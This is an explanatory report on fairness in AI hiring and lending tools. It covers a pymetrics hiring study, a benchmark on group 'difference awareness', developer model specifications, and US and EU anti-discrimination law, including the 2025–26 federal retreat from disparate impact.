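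### A hiring tool that passes overall but fails for some jobs

Paired tests use invented applicants, but some of the best evidence about real ones comes from a tool that isn't a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The applicants played online games, made by the company pymetrics, that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. A model for each position then sorted the applicants into "recommend" and "do not recommend".

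Overall, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule.

But American guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as failing for a group if it broke the rule and the difference was statistically significant. The tools failed much more often in some kinds of work than in others.

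| Type of job | Positions failing for Black applicants | Positions failing for Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 15 of 48 (31%) | 8 of 61 (13%) |
| Management | 9 of 34 (26%) | 0 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 24 of 115 (21%) | 13 of 140 (9%) |
| Office support | 5 of 41 (12%) | 4 of 43 (9%) |
| Sales | 5 of 64 (8%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| All positions with enough data | 136 of 772 (18%) | 75 of 883 (8%) |

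With so many tests, some positions will fail by chance. A stricter standard that allows for this reduces the overall shares to 11% for Black applicants and 5% for Asian applicants.

About 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions that failed for their group. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) mistakenly reports these as percentages of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 31%. According to the university, equal recommendation rates would have advanced 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people to the next stage.

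Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how combining results from different jobs can hide a racial gap. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 375 (75%) | 325 (65%) | 87% |
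| Finance | 150 (30%) | 250 (50%) | 60% |
| Both | 525 (52.5%) | 575 (57.5%) | 91% |

The finance tool recommends Black applicants at little more than half the rate of white applicants, yet the combined figures pass easily. Extra recommendations for warehouse jobs don't help applicants who want to work in finance.

Nobody knows yet what caused the real gaps. The games didn't ask about race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model. The gaps may come from what the models were trained to predict. Pymetrics trained each one to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, so the model favored people who resembled existing staff, not necessarily those who would do the job best. If the employer had hired unfairly in the past, the model could repeat the pattern.

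The study also can't show whether the tools misjudged anyone, because it has no record of how the rejected applicants would have performed. And only 40% of applicants reported their race.

Using the same supplier for many jobs can also mean that the same people are rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, more than you would expect if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that applicants would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Language models could have a similar effect if most employers relied on the same few.

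### When the right answer depends on the trait

In early 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of America's Founding Fathers or Nazi-era German soldiers sometimes got pictures of people of colour. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, there are good reasons to vary the doctor's race. But the Founding Fathers were particular white men, and a picture that changes their race is inaccurate.

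Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see Gemini's pictures of Nazis as part of a wider problem, in which developers treat any difference between groups as bias. They also found that Claude said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of China's last emperor. Of the 37 existing fairness tests for language models they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

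They distinguish three kinds of test:

- Descriptive tests ask about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation.
- Normative tests ask what should happen, such as who should get a loan.
- Correlation tests look for associations, for example by asking a model to complete "The woman worked as". They don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

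A request for a picture of a doctor has the same ambiguity as a correlation test, but a request for a picture of the Founding Fathers is mainly descriptive. An instruction to add variety can be reasonable for the first request but cause errors in the second.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four sets are descriptive, covering religion, occupations, American law and asylum. The other four are normative, covering harmful assumptions, offensive remarks, efforts to increase representation and cultural appropriation. In each set, half the questions have a correct answer that distinguishes between groups, and the other half have one that treats them the same. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may limit its search to Reform Jews, while most employers can't choose staff by religion.

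The researchers score each model in two ways. **Difference awareness** is the share of the first half on which the model picks the right group. **Contextual awareness** measures whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. It is

right group chosen / (right group chosen + groups wrongly treated as different).

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. A model that never distinguishes between groups has a difference awareness of zero. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever groups differ, scores 100% on difference awareness but 50% on contextual awareness.

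Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on two popular older tests but rarely above 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

The researchers gave three of the larger models four different instructions to be fair or avoid stereotypes, a common way to reduce bias, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could now answer that neither sex was. The main exception was asylum, where the instructions may have made models more likely to grant a group's claim instead of denying both. Telling models to pay more attention to group differences led them to also report differences where there were none.

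Getting facts wrong is clearly a failure, but a low score on a normative test may just reflect different values. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit more Black or white management analysts. The answer marked correct is Black, but Hughes, who defends colour-blindness, would presumably choose no extra effort for either group. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of these values, and recommend against averaging the eight scores.

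The same issue makes paired tests harder to design, even for hiring. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* argues that a CV tool should be able to tell a "Women in STEM" group from a "Men in STEM" group, but should treat women's and men's tennis the same. If a researcher swaps "women" for "men" in a CV and the model's answer changes, someone has to decide whether the swap also changed what the experience means.

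### What developers ask for

Developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., Anthropic, 2026) tells Claude never to help a business harm its users through "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics". This leaves the definition of discrimination to the law. The rule protects users, and a job applicant whose CV an employer uploads isn't a user.

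Claude is also supposed to consider other people's interests, and its constitution lists values for it to weigh, including "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "Protection of vulnerable groups". The first sounds closer to ignoring protected traits, and the second to the antisubordination view that policies shouldn't worsen inequality between groups. The list is in no particular order, so it doesn't settle what Claude should do when the two conflict. Discrimination is also not among the constitution's hard constraints, the few things Claude must never do.

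The constitution is clearer about factual questions. Claude is supposed to say only what it believes to be true, so it shouldn't deny a real difference between groups to seem fair. It should normally keep its opinions on contested political questions to itself. Those questions probably include affirmative action, so a Claude model that followed the constitution might decline to choose an answer on some of Wang and colleagues' normative tests.

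Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, but it acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Ignoring protected traits in hiring has those advantages. It is much harder to check whether a model has balanced equal treatment against protecting vulnerable groups.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The 2025 version includes rules titled "Uphold fairness" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. People on every side of this debate could agree with the first title. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that public rules matter for fairness because people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, so that they can object. However, a company could be equally open about a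 blind rule or one that favours a disadvantaged group.

The Model Spec separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules include limits on behaviour that could break the law. An employer whose instructions are legal could therefore have a lot of freedom to decide how the model judges applicants. Truthfulness is a default that changes only when someone explicitly asks, so the Model Spec, like Anthropic's constitution, favours accurate answers about real group differences.

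OpenAI says that greater intelligence won't settle these questions because people disagree about values. It also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. The hiring tests suggest that models from several companies similarly fall short of the companies' principles, since they sometimes favoured one race or sex even when told not to. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely partly on the law to set limits, so what their models may do in hiring depends on how the law defines discrimination.

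## What the law asks for: equal treatment or justified results

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but adversely affects a group without justification. An employer's efforts to avoid one can lead to the other.

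### Equal treatment, even when the average difference is real

Title VII protects individuals from discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other laws cover age and disability. For a hiring tool, the ban on disparate treatment comes close to the plain blindness rule. An employer can't use an applicant's sex just because doing so makes the tool more accurate.

Los Angeles required its female employees to pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that they do but still ruled against the city, because many individual women don't outlive the average man. So using the most accurate estimate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel would, is often illegal in hiring.

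The law makes a narrow exception where religion, sex or national origin is reasonably necessary for a job, but never for race. Employers can't defer to other people's racial preferences either. The widget factory in the earlier example would break the law if it turned Daryl down because the other workers were racist, no matter how many more widgets John would make there.

### Griggs and the three-step test

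Disparate impact began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both excluded more Black workers than white ones. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

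Duke Power's intentions are open to doubt. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion aimed at narrowing the doctrine, the company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect.

In 1989 the Court made these cases harder for workers to win, and in 1991 Congress reversed part of that decision and wrote disparate impact into the statute. A case now has three steps, which the hiring tool from the first section can illustrate:

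1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The tool selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which fails the four-fifths guideline.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) gives the example of showing that it predicts who will perform well. Of the people our tool selects, 80% would succeed, compared with 20% of those it rejects, so the employer would probably win this step.
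3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that works equally well and causes less disparity.

The law therefore uses unequal selection rates to decide when an employer has to justify a tool, but doesn't require equal rates. Title VII states that employers don't have to give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. The three steps don't mention equal error rates or calibration, though a worker might use differences in either as evidence that a tool works badly for one group.

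The first step can be difficult with software. A worker normally has to identify the specific practice that caused the gap. Showing that a company employs few people from group B isn't enough, because few of them may have applied. But if the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets a court treat them as one practice. A model that combines hundreds of facts into a single score would probably count as one practice.

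### When fixing a gap becomes unequal treatment

The same 1991 Act bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. An employer who notices the gap therefore can't fix it by lowering the threshold for group B, as the method of Hardt and colleagues would.

Throwing out a test because of its racial impact can also be illegal. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters it would consider for promotion, and white candidates did better than the others. The city feared that Black firefighters would sue for disparate impact, so it discarded the results. White firefighters and a Hispanic colleague who had done well then sued for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that an employer can discard results for this reason only if it has a strong basis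 in evidence for thinking it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and that New Haven had no such basis.

The Court went further on university admissions in 2023, when it ruled against Harvard and the University of North Carolina for considering applicants' race. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, as long as they judge the applicant as an individual. The ban would probably also cover a college that used race only to interpret grades more accurately, as in Sethi and Somanathan's example. The Office of Legal Counsel and others now rely on the ruling in arguments about hiring, although it wasn't about employment.

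Here is roughly how these rules apply to an employer with a hiring tool.

| What the employer does | Position under federal employment law |
|---|---|
| Gives the tool race or sex to improve its estimates | Disparate treatment, even if the estimates improve |
| Uses separate cut-offs for each group | Banned by the 1991 Act |
| Leaves the trait out and accepts the results | Equal treatment, but possibly disparate impact |
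| Discards the results because of the racial gap | Disparate treatment without a strong basis in evidence |
| Chooses in advance between equally good blind models | Probably legal under *Ricci*, but disputed |

### Searching among equally accurate models

The last row may offer a way out of the conflict. As Höltgen and Oliver found, models with almost the same accuracy can select very different numbers of men and women. An employer can search for a model with a smaller gap without letting any model see the trait:

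1. Train many models on the same records, with different settings or different sets of job-related facts, and give none of them race or sex.
2. Keep only those that predict job performance as well as the best one.
3. Compare selection rates by race and sex on past applications, using a separate file that the models can't read.
4. Choose the model with the smallest gap, and apply it with one threshold to every new applicant.

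Suppose the employer's current tool selects 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, and 800 of the 1,000 would succeed. The search finds another model that selects 550 from A and 450 from B, and 800 of those would also succeed. The ratio of selection rates rises from 67% to 82%, which passes the four-fifths guideline, and the employer gets just as many successful workers.

An employer that compares models before scoring any real applicants has a legal argument that its case differs from New Haven's. In *Ricci*, the Court allowed employers to consider how a test will affect different groups while they are still designing it, and this employer is arguably still at that stage. New Haven acted only after candidates had studied for the exam, taken it and earned their results.

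An employer that tries a thousand models may pick one that happens to reward long hair, like the method Lipton and colleagues criticized. It may also pick one whose small gap was just luck, so it should test the chosen model on new records.

But the trait still affects which model the employer chooses, and someone who loses a place because of the switch could object. The Office of Legal Counsel supports this objection, arguing that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling on voting rights, and partly on a dissent by Justice Alito in a case the Court declined to hear, so the point is far from settled for hiring software.

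The Office also argues that refusing an alternative with less racial effect and no downside for the employer can be a sign of hidden discrimination. If the Office is right on both points, an employer might be sued by some people for rejecting the second model and by others for choosing it because of its racial effect.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directs federal agencies but can't repeal an Act of Congress. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) cited the order when it stopped investigating disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The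 Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan, pointing to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that its disparate-impact rules were unconstitutional. Its argument goes like this. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and from pressing others to do so. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others. If employers have to justify every gap at great expense, they have a reason to avoid gaps by hiring according to race. The Office therefore wants disparate impact to serve only as a way of uncovering probable intentional discrimination. It proposes three corrections:

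1. Business necessity becomes a low bar. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.
2. Workers have to show, from the start of a case, that the specific practice caused the gap.
3. Workers have to prove that an alternative would cause less disparity and be equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

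The third correction would matter a lot for model searches, because the worker would probably lose if the alternative model in our example found 795 successful people instead of 800, or cost more to run.

The first correction is the most far-reaching. The Office would presume that requirements such as high school graduation and aptitude tests are job-related, though they closely resemble the ones Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The Office reconciles this presumption with *Griggs* by pointing to the serious risk that Duke Power was discriminating on purpose. But the Supreme Court decided the case on the basis that an employer's good intentions don't make a practice lawful if it holds back minority groups and is unrelated to the job.

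The Justice Department presented the opinion as allowing businesses to "hire based on performance". But the opinion also rejects the main way federal rules make employers check whether a test predicts performance. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which include the four-fifths rule, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact has to validate it, for example with data showing that high scorers do better work. The Office's complaint about the paperwork is fair, since the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. But for a new kind of AI score, a plausible explanation of why it should work is much weaker evidence than a comparison with later performance. The pymetrics models, for example, looked for people who resembled current staff, which sounds job-related whether or not such people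 do the job best.

### What the agencies rescinded

Several agencies acted on the same view over the following months. On June 29, the EEOC (2026) voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had described when employers could take race or sex into account to remedy discrimination. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that as of July 6, employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand. But an employer that relies on those decisions now takes a bigger risk.

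On October 28, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to rescind its 2012 guidance cautioning employers about using arrest and conviction records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). An AI hiring tool that uses arrest records can repeat any bias in policing, as with COMPAS. The guidance wasn't binding law, so a worker can still challenge such a tool in court on that ground.

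The federal government is also moving to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. The OPM, its personnel office, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But in June 2026 the government renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), which advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for their race and sex.

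Regulators will have less information about the people who get hired. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workers by type of job. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the EEOC proposed ending this requirement in July 2026, arguing that the data were unnecessary and might encourage discrimination. The EEOC approved the change on December 8, again by a 2–1 vote, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports never covered rejected applicants, so they couldn't show whether a particular tool was unfair, but they could help regulators decide where to look.

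In lending, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule effective July 21, 2026, also removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders now have less reason to check whether a blind model overcharges women, as happened with the model that Coots and colleagues studied. A regulation has more legal force than an opinion or guidance, but courts decide for themselves what the Act means and could disagree with the Bureau. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims.

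The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

### The case that disparate impact is constitutional

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied to the Office of Legal Counsel in November 2026, in an essay summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office sees a conflict with the Constitution only because it has misdescribed how Title VII works. The statute lets an employer keep a test it can justify, whatever gap the test produces. It doesn't require employers to hire in proportion to race, which is how the Office reads it.

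Kim and Johnson also object that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that the Office ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions applying it. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, and Kim and Johnson argue that it had the power to do so under both the Fourteenth Amendment and its authority to regulate commerce.

A group of former EEOC leaders published a similar rebuttal on July 1, which Husch Blackwell summarizes. They point out that since 1964, Title VII has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that concerns effects as well as motives. They add that the Office relies heavily on a concurring opinion that Justice Scalia wrote alone in *Ricci*, although the majority had already reconciled the two parts of the law.

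The Office's best evidence that employers respond to the law by counting people by race is that New Haven did so. But New Haven lost its case, which gives other employers a strong legal reason not to copy it. The Office can reply that most employers would act more quietly than a city that throws out an exam, and that the Supreme Court warned in 2015 that disparate impact without proper limits could lead to quotas. One city's example can't show how often employers count people by race in response to the law.

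Kim and Johnson seem to have the stronger argument about the statute's text. The 1991 Act requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. Presuming that nearly all practices are job-related comes close to making the worker prove the opposite, and Congress passed that part of the Act to take a similar burden off workers. The Office answers that the law would be unconstitutional without its reading, so the dispute depends on whether the pressure on employers is as strong as the Office claims.

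### Private suits and state law

An opinion from the Office doesn't bind judges, so only the courts or Congress can settle this. Title VII still includes disparate impact, and workers can still sue under it. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep using the established test. Crowell & Moring expects employers to start using the Justice Department's arguments in their defence, which would give judges a chance to rule on them.

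Private suits can't fully replace a federal agency, though. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Burrows considers existing law one of the few tools for holding employers accountable. But rejected applicants rarely know which software scored them and almost never see how it scored other people.

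*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known attempt. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the systems of Workday, which sells software to employers, and got none of them. He sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, which Workday denies.

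The Justice Department's opinion may not affect that age claim much. Disparate impact by age falls under a separate law, which the Department expressly left out of its opinion because the Constitution limits unequal treatment by age less strictly than by race.

States can also go further than federal law. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

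In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law, which would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The duty covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment, so leaving out the trait would not have been enough. The law made an exception for AI used only to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, the kind of preference that supporters of blindness reject. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, shortly before the duty was due to take effect. The state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply to employers that use AI.

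### Europe: collect the trait, but don't decide by it

The EU also forbids both kinds of discrimination, which it calls direct and indirect. A neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is illegal unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

European law is stricter than American law about using sex to set insurance prices. A 2004 directive banned the practice but let countries exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex made a real difference to risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, challenged the exemption. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 21, 2012, because an exemption with no time limit contradicted the directive's goal of equal treatment.

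Suppose a car insurer has equal numbers of male and female customers, and expects claims of €600 a year from the average man and €400 from the average woman. Before the ruling, it could charge men and women different prices. Now it must charge a man and a woman with the same car and driving record the same price. If it knows only their sex, it has to charge each of them about €500. The careful man who used to pay for other men's accidents is better off, and the average woman pays more than her claims cost.

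Insurers can still use facts that are correlated with sex. Under European Commission guidance, for example, they can use engine size if it is a risk factor in its own right. If men drive more powerful cars, they may still pay more on average. An insurer that used a fact only because it revealed sex would have a much weaker legal case.

Checking for this kind of bias often requires sensitive data, and European privacy law restricts the use of information about race, religion and health. The AI Act of 2024 makes a limited exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools. They may process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must show that other data, such as artificial records, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid passing it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the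 bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other kinds of AI and to companies that use AI systems without building them.

The AI Act's exception covers privacy law only, so an employer that finds a gap still can't simply give one group a lower threshold.
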